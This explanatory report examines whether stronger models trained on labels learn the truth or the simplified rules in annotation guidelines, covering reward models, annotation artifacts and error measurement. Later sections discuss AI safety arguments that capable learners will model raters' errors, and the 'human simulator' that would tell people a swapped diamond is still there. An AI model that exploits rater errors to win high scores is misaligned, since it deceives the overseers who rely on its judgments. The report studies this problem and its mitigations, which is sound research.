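# Do stronger models learn the truth behind their labels or the simplified rules in annotation guidelines?

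## Labels, guidelines and the two things a model can learn

Many AI systems learn from labels. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "spam" for an email, or "accurate" or "inaccurate" for a chatbot's reply. The people who assign labels, called labelers or annotators, usually work from an annotation guideline, which is a set of written instructions with rules and examples. Developers then train a model to give the same kind of label to new examples.

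Guidelines tend to replace a hard question with an easy one. An expert may need an hour to find out whether an answer is accurate, while anyone can see whether it cites a source. The two questions usually have the same answer, so a model that learns from the labels could learn either the quality the guideline's author cared about or the rule that stood in for it.

### From labels to reward models and judges

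Some labelers are crowd workers who do very short tasks, while others are specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who now train commercial AI systems include corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

Much of this work consists of comparing answers. As Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the standard procedure, people see several responses to the same query and record which they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the chatbot by reinforcement learning so that its responses earn high scores. The score has a definite meaning. In WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, scaled it so that the difference between two scores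 gives the probability of a preference:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A one-point lead for A corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeler picks A. The training target is the labeler's choice, and the formula has no term for whether A is actually the better answer.

A "learned judge" is any model that grades outputs, whether developers trained it on labels or only gave it written instructions, so a reward model is one kind of learned judge. The appeal of learned judges is mostly economic. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call collecting human preferences and annotations slow and expensive, and describe language models as an attractive substitute.

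### Why guidelines simplify

WebGPT shows how much labeling can cost. Each comparison took a labeler about ten minutes, and the team collected around 21,500 of them. The median advertised pay in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board's running tally, was $50 an hour in early December 2026. At that rate, each comparison would cost about $8 and the whole set about $180,000, before any management or checking. Data workers in the United States also face time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*.

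Nakano and colleagues asked labelers to judge whether each claim in an answer had support, meaning a reliable reference or common knowledge. Even with ten minutes per item, they did not ask labelers to research whether the answer was true, because they thought that would be difficult and subjective. Judging support was easier, and the team could write an unambiguous procedure for it, which raised agreement between labelers, though only to 73%. The team acknowledged that this training rewards a model for picking references that labelers will find convincing, even when they misrepresent the evidence as a whole, and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

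The other main reason for simple rules is agreement. *Inter-annotator agreement* measures how consistently different people label the same items, and *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes the idea that data are reliable when labelers agree as a fundamental assumption of annotation. Detailed rules raise agreement considerably. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues had separate groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Members of a group agreed 72.5% of the time when given only a short definition of hate speech, and 93.7% of the time when given a detailed guideline. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.15 to 0.78.

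Guidelines therefore grow rule by rule. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find ambiguities and missing rules before labeling began. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studied arguments with unstated parts, and its agreement on a similar scale rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three rounds of revision. The largest gain came after the team added a rule limiting the task to controversial content. The pressure remains even when the annotators are experts. *Thomson* (2026), which covers annotation by clinicians, lawyers and financial analysts, treats their time as so scarce that the process itself has to produce the agreement.

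But people can agree and still be wrong. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) compares this to measuring height with bathroom scales. Repeated readings will match closely, and weight does correlate with height, but the scales don't measure height. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, found in their own work that increasingly precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality. They cite ACE 2002, a dataset of relations between people and places, whose rules required labelers to assume that geographic relations are static. Labelers therefore had to mark a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from "the chaos in the nation's capital" as locating her in the capital.

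The ACE rule is a *guideline shortcut*, a simple rule, stated or implied in a guideline, that usually but not always gives the label the author wanted. A labeler who notices an exception has little reason to report it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes precarious data workers who put compliance with the client ahead of their honest judgment to avoid economic penalties.

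### Systematic and random errors

A shortcut produces wrong labels of a particular sort. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labeling as a form of measurement and write each observed label as the true label plus an error, which they split into three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the labeler + circumstances of the moment

Their example is a claim-checking task. A labeler without medical knowledge makes a stable mistake, marking "vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures" as false each time the claim appears. Another labeler marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one time and false the next, perhaps from fatigue.

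A *systematic error* follows a pattern, so someone who knew the pattern could predict the error from the input. A *random error* cannot be predicted this way. Errors from a guideline shortcut are systematic, and every labeler who obeys the rule makes the same mistake on the same item. A majority vote among five labelers therefore reduces errors caused by fatigue but not errors caused by a rule that all five follow.

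### One rule, 1,000 answers, three judges

Suppose a guideline contains the instruction "mark an answer accurate if it cites a source", and labelers apply it without error to 1,000 answers. The rule gives the true label for 850 of them and the wrong label for the other 150, the disputed answers, which either cite a source but are false or cite nothing but are true. Three judges are trained on such labels.

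| Judge | Disputed answers on which it follows the rule | Agreement with the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-copying | 150 of 150 | 100% | 85% |
| Mixed | 100 of 150 | 95% | 90% |
| Truth-tracking | 0 of 150 | 85% | 100% |

Developers normally test a model on labeled examples held back from training. If those labels come from the same guideline, the test score is the one in the agreement column, and it ranks the judges in the wrong order. The rule-copying judge gets a perfect score, while the truth-tracking judge loses a point each time it gives the correct answer and the label is wrong. Adding more test items labeled this way only increases confidence in the wrong ranking.

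Careful teams can deliberately build a guideline's rules into their labels. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), when labelers disagreed because one of them had not followed the instructions, the team kept the label that followed them. For instance, a wrong day of the week counted as a name error because the guideline classified it that way. This policy makes the data consistent and also guarantees that the test set contains the guideline's rules.

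Random errors would do much less harm. If the 150 wrong labels had been spread at random, there would be no rule to copy, and no judge could expect to outscore the truth-tracking one on fresh labels. In 2008 Reidsma and Carletta showed the difference in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, using a simulation where they knew every true label. They corrupted the labels, trained a small neural network on 2,000 examples, and scored it on 1,000 more, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. With random errors, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated labeler overused one label, the network learned to do the same, and at lower levels of agreement it scored higher against the corrupted labels than against the true ones. This inflation could appear even at a kappa above 0.8, which the field took as a guarantee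 of good data, if the input predicted the true label only weakly.

The numbers in the citation example are invented, but current systems do produce answers of the disputed kind. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested language models with search and checked 727 citations on one set of questions. Of these, 33 belonged to out-of-date answers, and 27 of those 33 were unfaithful to the page they cited. People can fall for such citations even without a guideline. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used votes on paired answers to estimate how strongly various features are associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. This result is correlational, and it depends on who is voting. In *SciArena* (2025), where users compare answers about scientific literature, supporting citations helped an answer and irrelevant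 ones hurt it.

### Measuring how much a student copies

It helps to call the source of the labels the supervisor and the model trained on them the student. Burns and colleagues introduced a measure called *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, for experiments in which a small model supervises a larger one:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

All three terms are accuracies against the truth. The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when trained on true labels. In the example, the supervisor is the guideline as labelers apply it, which is 85% accurate. If the ceiling is 100%, the mixed judge has a PGR of (90 − 85) / (100 − 85), or 33%. The rule-copying judge has a PGR of 0% and the truth-tracking judge 100%.

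PGR measures how far a student has risen above its labels, but not what causes its remaining errors. A careless judge that never learned the citation rule but errs on a tenth of both the disputed and the undisputed answers would be right on 90%, so its PGR would also be 33%. It differs from the mixed judge in *error agreement*, the share of the supervisor's errors on which the student gives the supervisor's answer. This is 100 of 150, or 67%, for the mixed judge and 15 of 150, or 10%, for the careless judge.

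When a task has only two labels, any mistake on a disputed answer counts as agreement with the supervisor, whatever caused it. This weakens error agreement as a measure, and the problem applies to all of the language benchmarks in Burns and colleagues' study, because they converted them to two-label tasks. Disputed answers may well be the hard ones, too. Suppose the same model, trained on true labels, still misjudges 60 of the 150 disputed answers because a false claim with a respectable citation is difficult to catch. Its error agreement is then 40%, though it never saw a label that followed the rule. The labels can account for only the remaining 27 points of the mixed judge's 67%. The ceiling also drops to 94%, which raises the mixed judge's PGR from 33% to 56% without any change in its behavior.

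Correcting for chance solves part of this. Goel and colleagues start from a statistic called error consistency. It takes the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected if their errors were independent, and divides by the largest possible excess. Measured against the guideline's labels, the careless judge scores 0 and the mixed judge 0.77. Yet the model trained on true labels scores 0.53, only because the disputed answers are hard for it. Error consistency is designed to detect such difficulty. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, derives that the statistic reflects whether the same items are hard for a model and for people.

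Measuring copying therefore requires a control, a model of the same kind trained on true labels. Goel and colleagues used one with students of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On test items where the supervisor was wrong and the control was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time on average. In the other 28.1% of cases, it repeated an error that the control had avoided.

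### What "more capable" can mean

As models get more capable, do they move towards the rule-copying judge or the truth-tracking one? The answer may depend on what has increased.

A model can be stronger because it has more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. More parameters let it represent finer patterns, including the citation rule and its exceptions. It can also be stronger because of better pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from general text before it sees any labels. Good pretraining may let a model recognize that a cited claim is false, but it may equally teach the model what people tend to find convincing. Finally, the model can get more training on the labels themselves, through more examples or more passes over them. Only this extra training on labels gives the model more evidence of the guideline's rule. Burns and colleagues note that a student that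 simply fitted an unlimited supply of its supervisor's labels would imitate the supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero.

Experiments often vary several of these quantities together. The students in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* span seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, so a larger student has also had more pretraining, although the team separately tracked accuracy during training on the labels. Nakano and colleagues varied two of the quantities for their reward model. Doubling the number of comparisons raised its accuracy by about 1.8%, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 0.4%, with a noisier trend. Accuracy here means predicting labelers' choices, so it could rise because the model got better at spotting persuasive references rather than true claims.

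## How instructions to annotators shape the labels

The citation rule in the example above is invented, but the instructions behind many real datasets are available, and researchers have checked how those instructions affected the data. These audits look for a pattern in the finished dataset, test whether it predicts the labels or hurts a trained model, and try to trace its origin. Most audits so far cover datasets of examples written by crowd workers. Reward models and judges learn from verdicts on existing items, so the few audits of such verdicts are more relevant to this report's question.

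### Guessing the label from half of the input

The best-known early audits dealt with natural language inference. In this task, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. The label depends on how the premise and hypothesis relate, so it should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone.

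The hypothesis alone often reveals the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier that was given only the hypotheses. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, while always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, it got 52% to 54%. The classifier succeeded because many workers wrote their hypotheses in the same few ways. For a true hypothesis, they made the premise vaguer, such as by changing "dog" to "animal". For a possibly true (neutral) one, they added a purpose or a cause, and for a false one they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping. Length also helped predict the label, since half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. Patterns like these are called *annotation artifacts*. They come from the way people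 wrote or labeled a dataset, and they allow a model to predict the label without doing the task.

Some of the tricks resemble an example in the instructions. The SNLI guideline illustrated the task with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and three hypotheses: "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). In the corpus, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" are typical of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues thought the example had probably primed the workers, but they couldn't test this because they had no data collected without it.

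As Gururangan and colleagues point out, artifacts skew which examples a dataset contains but don't make any particular example incorrect. The sentence about animals outdoors, for instance, does follow from the premise, because a dog is an animal. A guideline shortcut does put wrong labels on particular items, but artifacts and shortcuts both give a model something easier to learn than the task.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, a classifier given only the hypotheses did better than always guessing the most common label. The gain was largest on SNLI, where the classifier scored 69%, compared with 34% for guessing. There was no gain on three of the five datasets where workers had judged ready-made pairs.

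This is only weak evidence in favor of judging. The four datasets without any gain are also the four smallest, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, and on each the classifier gave the most common label every time. It may have had too little data to find a pattern. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which features such as negation strongly predicted the labels in one of the four, a judged dataset called SICK.

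### From the instructions to the data

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the instructions given to crowd workers with the data those workers produced for 14 benchmarks, most of them for question answering. They identified the most frequent word pattern among the examples in each set of instructions, then counted it in the data. On average, it appeared in 73% of the instruction examples and about 61% of the data. One benchmark, Quoref, tests whether a reader can work out which person or thing a phrase refers to. About 36% of its instruction examples begin "What is the name", as do about 59% of the questions that workers wrote.

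To check whether such questions are just the natural ones to ask, the team had ten graduate students write questions with and without examples in the instructions. For the Quoref task, the pattern appeared in 32% of questions when the students saw examples and 8% when they didn't. For a task about how long events last, "how long" appeared in 68% of questions with examples and 38% without. The group was small, but the comparison suggests that the examples caused much of the repetition and the task itself caused some.

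Unlike the word "nobody" in SNLI, these patterns needn't reveal the answer. A question that begins "What is the name" doesn't indicate which name is correct. But a model trained on a narrow set of questions may fail on others. Parmar and colleagues tested this by training models only on questions with the pattern. On DROP, a benchmark of numerical questions about texts, the score (F1, on a scale of 0 to 100) was 75.7 for new questions with the pattern and 31.8 for those without it. After training on all the data, the same kind of model scored 76.0 on questions with the pattern and 78.9 on those without it, so the questions without it were not harder in themselves.

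The team also compared two sizes each of T5 and BART, language model families from around 2020. They report that average scores were 24.5% lower on examples outside the pattern for the smaller T5 (220 million parameters) and 8.3% lower for the larger one (770 million). They conclude that large models are generally less sensitive to the instructions. But the average for the smaller T5 includes DROP, which they tested with a different model and at only one size. The table leaves DROP out.

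| Model family | Training questions | Drop outside the pattern, smaller model | Drop outside the pattern, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Only those with the pattern | 16% | 8% |
| T5 | All | 10% | 3% |
| BART | Only those with the pattern | 28% | 22% |
| BART | All | 10% | 10% |

Larger size helps in three rows and makes no difference in the last. The first row depends heavily on ROPES, a reading benchmark with only 42 test questions that fit the pattern. Without ROPES, the drops for T5 are 14% and 10%. These results are slight evidence that larger models generalize better beyond the instructions, and the models tested are tiny by current standards.

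A single word can also spread from a guideline into the data. *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* (Hansen and Søgaard, 2021) studied CCPE-M, a collection of movie conversations in which trained assistants played the part of a computer program. Of the 324 words in the assistants' guideline, 20 were forms of "like". The assistants used the word in their first turn in 72% of the conversations, and when they did, 58% of users repeated it in their reply.

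Hansen and Søgaard then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognize sentences that state a preference, and replaced the verb "like" in the test sentences. With "love" in its place, the score hardly changed. With "am out of this world passionate about", the worst of four replacements, it fell by 5.3 points. On 211 sentences from the forum Reddit, it fell by 13.2. (The points are again F1, not accuracy.)

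Retraining the model on data with some uses of "like" swapped for other phrases recovered 4.5 of the 5.3 points, but only 1.6 of the 13.2 points lost on Reddit. Most of the Reddit drop therefore probably comes from other differences between spoken interviews and forum posts.

Instructions also have limited influence. Hansen and Søgaard examined a second dataset, Taskmaster-1, in which people booked movie tickets under one of two guidelines that listed the details in opposite orders. The movie came up before the city in 75% of conversations when the guideline listed it first, and in 57% when it didn't. But people mentioned the movie before the theater in 88% of conversations under one guideline and 86% under the other.

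### Datasets written by language models

Gururangan and colleagues suggested that crowd workers use tricks because they want to work quickly. Haste can't explain the artifacts in text from language models, which are stronger than those in the crowd workers' text. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the instructions for SNLI's crowd workers to three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) and had the models write new hypotheses for a third of the training premises. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses got between 86% and 96% right on the new datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

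The models were more repetitive than people. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training set of about 134,000 pairs. Some repetition came straight from the instructions. The words "Someone" and "catch" are signs that a Llama 2 sentence is neutral, and both occur in the neutral example in the prompt.

Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the original SNLI labels. A team that checks its labels only for correctness would therefore miss the artifacts.

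### The same items under different instructions

Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, tested how instructions affect judgments by having the same 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage labeled under different guidelines. They asked 1,013 Americans whether sentences were arguments and gave each person one of four published guidelines, slightly adapted. The loosest accepted any opinionated claim, while the strictest required evidence. The annotators were split roughly equally among liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men, and every sentence received one label from each group under each guideline.

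Annotators labelled the fewest sentences as arguments under the strictest guideline. The choice of guideline also had a large effect on measured performance. Jakobsen and colleagues trained BERT on about 17,000 other sentences with older labels and tested it on the 600. Its F1 was 0.69 to 0.72, depending on the group of annotators, against new labels made under a reconstruction of the guideline behind its training data. It was 0.58 to 0.67 against labels made under the other three guidelines. Some of this gap may arise because F1 depends on how many sentences count as arguments. Within any one guideline, F1 differed by at most 0.04 between the four groups of annotators, so the guideline affected the score more than the group did in this test.

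Smaller changes also affect the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a labeling task for hate speech and offensive language. The share of posts that annotators marked as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and so did the predictions of models trained on those labels. Language models used as annotators also apply definitions literally. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) had three models label a report of about a dozen people protesting outside a high school. All three counted it as a protest when the definition required at least three participants, and none did when it required at least 50.

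The study closest to a guideline shortcut, *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), compared two ways of labeling rule violations. The researchers wrote simple codes for office clothing, school meals, apartment dogs and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of labelers saw the code and judged directly whether an item violated it. Another group never saw the code and only marked which features were present, and the researchers counted any marked feature as a violation. This second method is a common way to save money, and it should logically give the same result as direct judgment.

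The mechanical procedure was consistently harsher than direct judgment, in which labelers gave borderline items the benefit of the doubt. The share of labelers whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher under the mechanical procedure for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The two procedures gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, including 63% of the meals whose features were in dispute. Telling the second group what the judgment was for did not remove the difference.

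Models trained on the mechanical labels learned to judge too harshly. In all four settings, they reported too many violations and predicted direct judgments less accurately than models trained on direct judgments. The average loss in accuracy was as large as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the training data.

A stronger model made up for only part of this. For the online comments, Balagopalan and colleagues replaced a small language model, ALBERT, with the larger BERT and kept the mechanical labels. Accuracy against direct judgments rose by 2.1 points. Keeping ALBERT but training it on direct judgments raised accuracy by 5.5 points. On contested comments, the larger model added 1.0 point and direct judgments added 6.4. These figures are only suggestive because the ranking of the two models varied between training runs. It is also debatable which labeling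 procedure gives the right answer, and Balagopalan and colleagues leave that open. But if the aim is to reproduce how people enforce a rule, direct judgments are the truth and the mechanical labels contain a systematic error.

### Separating the rule, the labeler's habits and chance

Some patterns in a dataset come from labelers' own habits rather than their instructions, and a model can learn those instead. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets written by crowd workers. One of them, OpenBookQA, has about 5,500 science questions by 84 people, the most productive of whom wrote 24%. Adding each question's writer to BERT's input raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. BERT could also often recognize the most productive writers from their text alone.

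When Geva and colleagues tested BERT on OpenBookQA questions by people who had contributed nothing to the training data, accuracy fell by up to 23 points. The new authors might simply have written harder questions. To check this, the team took each of the most productive authors and moved 10% to 30% of that author's questions into the training set. If the questions were just harder, a few more examples shouldn't help much. In OpenBookQA and a similar dataset, CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, so the model had been unfamiliar with the author's habits. In MultiNLI, which has far more examples and authors, accuracy hardly moved, and difficulty was the better explanation.

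The effect of labelers' habits also depends on the guidelines. In the study by Jakobsen and colleagues, women and men, and liberals and conservatives, labeled arguments at significantly different rates under three of the guidelines but not under the loosest one. Habits are also not easy to predict from who the labelers are. *Who and What?* (2026) analyzes labels given under a single set of guidelines and attributes much of the variation to individual reactions to particular items, rather than to the labelers' characteristics or the items alone.

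The measurement model from the last section is meant to separate such sources. Chew and colleagues applied it to 500 inference pairs from MultiNLI. Four annotators had labeled each pair and explained their choices, and two months later they judged all the labels and explanations again without knowing whose they were. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much the odds of an error varied across items, labelers and rounds.

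The main source of variation in labeling errors depended on which label was treated as true. When it was the consensus label, errors varied most between items. An item one standard deviation harder than average had about 2.1 times the usual odds of an error, compared with about 1.3 times for a similarly large difference between annotators and 1.2 times for one between rounds. When it was the label the annotator still endorsed two months later, errors hardly varied between items, but an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average had about 3.3 times the usual odds. The figures for annotators are rough because there were only four of them.

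The regression has no term for the guideline. Adding one shows why the rule is so hard to detect:

label = truth + effect of the rule + difficulty of the item + tendency of the labeler + circumstances of the moment

Averaging over many annotators removes most of the last two terms but leaves the effect of the rule. If the consensus then serves as the truth, the rule's error is not counted as error. If experts supply the truth instead, the error shows up as item difficulty, because all the annotators get the same items wrong. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may agree because they learned from the same guidelines. Normal practice makes this likely, since projects also test new annotators against answers already settled, as *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes.

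A second guideline makes the effect visible. If similar groups label the same item under guidelines A and B, the truth and the difficulty cancel out:

average label under A − average label under B = effect of A − effect of B

In the study by Balagopalan and colleagues, this difference averages 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs. It measures how far apart two sets of instructions are, but finding out which is closer to the truth requires a separate check.

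### Does a model use the pattern?

An audit can prove that a pattern exists and that some model can exploit it, but not that a stronger model will. A classifier given only the hypothesis must rely on artifacts and general knowledge, whereas a normal model can also use the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested models that read both the premise and the hypothesis. They split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts, but the hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons. A model that copied the classifier would have scored zero on the hard examples, so the best model did much more than follow artifacts.

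For a cleaner test, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took examples that a hypothesis-only model labels correctly and edited only the premise so that the right label changed. Models trained on full examples were able to follow the change, even when the hypothesis strongly signaled the original label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that some models still rely on patterns in part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

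Even the encouraging results may not carry over to guideline shortcuts. The artifacts in SNLI point to the wrong label in about a third of cases, and those cases reward a model for reading the premise. When labelers apply a shortcut consistently, the labels follow it on the disputed items too, so no training example rewards a model for departing from it.

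## The argument that a better learner copies the labeler

A well-known argument in AI safety holds that more capable learners will copy labelers' errors more closely. It has four premises:

1. Labels contain errors that follow a pattern.
2. Training rewards a model for matching the labels.
3. A model that predicts the errors matches the labels better than a model that reports the truth.
4. A more capable learner is more likely to find the model that matches best.

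### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version of this argument in *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be catastrophic. Item 20 is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings therefore includes the errors, and a model that learns this explanation will predict high scores for answers that mislead raters. Yudkowsky adds that a system that perfectly learned and maximized such scores would kill the raters. A claim about what learned judges copy depends only on the earlier step about the best explanation.

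An older article, Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, explains why the best model of the labels would include the labeler's errors. Suppose an AI has to learn what a strawberry is. One person puts objects in front of its camera, and another presses a button whenever she thinks she sees a strawberry. Real strawberries affect what she believes, so a model of her beliefs already accounts for them. A model of strawberries alone can't explain why she also pressed the button for a plastic one. Concepts causally closer to the button press, such as her beliefs, therefore predict the labels better if the AI is smart enough to understand them.

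*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera there will show. Its developers also want it to answer questions about the vault, so they train it on answers from people who watch the video. This training may produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI has worked out, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the video would say. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is still there.

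The two models give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. Any human mistake in the labels favors the simulator, because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, since even perfect labels would not rule out the simulator. Both models would fit those labels equally well, and the outcome would depend on which one the training process finds more easily. A guideline shortcut introduces errors that only the simulator reproduces, so the simulator fits the labels better.

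### Are the errors regular?

Guideline shortcuts fit Yudkowsky's description better than most human errors do. The errors they cause are systematic and easy to describe briefly, because someone wrote down or clearly implied the rule that produces them. Human error in general may be less systematic. *Who and What?*, for example, attributed much of the variation in labels to individual reactions to particular items. If nobody can predict those reactions from the input, they act as random errors, and a model can't gain by copying them.

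Even people who accept that labelers' errors are regular may reject the conclusion that a better learner will copy them. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), one team member mostly agreed with item 20 but called it misleading. This person wrote that a major hope is to make the process that oversees a model smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit errors in the process. Smarter oversight would help with mistakes that come from ignorance, but it would help less with a shortcut in the guidelines, because an expert who has to mark every answer with a citation as accurate will produce the same labels as a novice.

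### Does training reward copying?

Standard training rewards a match with the labels, and by that measure the rule-copying judge in the citation example beat the truth-tracking one. Real labelers are less consistent than the ones in that example, but their inconsistency doesn't necessarily lead a model to learn the truth. Suppose they follow the citation rule on 60% of disputed answers and give the true label on the rest, with no pattern that a model could detect. A model that has to choose one label per answer will match their labels most often by following the rule on every disputed answer, which is more consistently than the labelers follow it themselves. If they followed the rule less than half the time, the model would match them most often by always giving the true label.

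Free-text answers also encourage a model to imitate people. A comment on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that predicting which wording a person would use probably takes a good understanding of how people think. Fixed labels such as "accurate" and "inaccurate" avoid this problem.

Developers can also change what they reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative, so an honest answer goes unpenalized unless someone confidently rejects it. A commenter on *A problem and three ideas* recommends the same approach, arguing that the honest model and the human-predicting model must have exactly equal losses, or training will favor the human-predicting one wherever labels are wrong.

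This proposal works for borderline judgments, but a clear rule makes people confident. A labeler taught that answers without a source are inaccurate will firmly reject a true one. Christiano and colleagues have two other relevant ideas. An AI critic could point out how a judgment might be wrong, which would expose a shortcut if labelers were free to act on the criticism. Developers could also find the few labels that most influence the model, then recheck or discard them. This second approach is harder when 2% of a large dataset follows the same rule, because no single label has much influence.

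### Does a more capable learner find the rule?

This premise is the weakest. In Arbital's example, the AI understands strawberries before it understands people, so it begins to copy human mistakes only above some high level of intelligence. With a guideline shortcut, the order is usually reversed. A small model can spot a citation, and it may follow a rule that favors citations because it can't judge accuracy. In that case, a model would need to be more capable to learn the truth.

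A more capable learner may also need fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest model, developers can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. People can also check a smaller set more carefully, but this removes shortcut errors only if they check the labels against the truth rather than the guideline. The team also warns that some methods of speeding up learning could favor the human simulator.

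### How many labels does it take?

Training uses a finite number of labels and usually starts from a pretrained model. Pretraining may make the truth more salient than the rule, meaning that the model can use the truth more readily. Training would then need enough labels to overcome this advantage, and a simplified calculation can show how many.

A learner could use Bayes' rule to decide whether labels report the truth or follow the citation rule, allowing for 10% random error in either case. The two hypotheses differ only on disputed answers, where the truth and the rule give opposite labels. A disputed answer has a 90% chance of getting the rule's label under the rule hypothesis and a 10% chance under the truth hypothesis. Each disputed answer with the rule's label therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the rule by 9. This is about 3.2 bits of evidence (log2(9)), where each bit doubles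 the odds.

Suppose the learner initially favors the truth by 20 bits, or about a million to one. Six disputed labels shift the odds by a factor of about 531,000, which leaves the truth ahead by roughly two to one. The seventh puts the rule ahead by more than four to one. If one label in 50 is disputed, the learner will see seven of them in about 350 labels. In general:

labels needed ≈ head start in bits / (share disputed × log2((1 − error rate) / error rate))

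The table gives the number of labels for other starting odds and rates of random error, again with one label in 50 disputed. The number of disputed labels is rounded up to a whole number.

| Head start for the truth | 1% random error | 10% random error | 30% random error | 40% random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 100 | 200 | 450 | 900 |
| 20 bits | 200 | 350 | 850 | 1,750 |
| 100 bits | 800 | 1,600 | 4,100 | 8,550 |
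| 1,000 bits | 7,550 | 15,800 | 40,950 | 85,500 |

Labels can overcome even enormous starting odds fairly quickly. Going from 10 bits to 20 raises the odds from about a thousand to one to about a million to one, but at most doubles the number of labels needed. Random error slows the process, because a learner that expects many random errors can dismiss a disputed label as one of them. Quality control that removes only random errors would therefore make the rule easier to learn.

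These numbers hold only if every disputed label follows the rule. If labelers do make random errors on 10% of items, some disputed answers will get the true label. The average evidence per disputed label then drops from 3.2 bits to 2.5, and the 20-bit head start lasts for about 400 labels instead of 350. If labelers follow the rule on only 60% of disputed answers, the head start lasts for about 1,600 labels.

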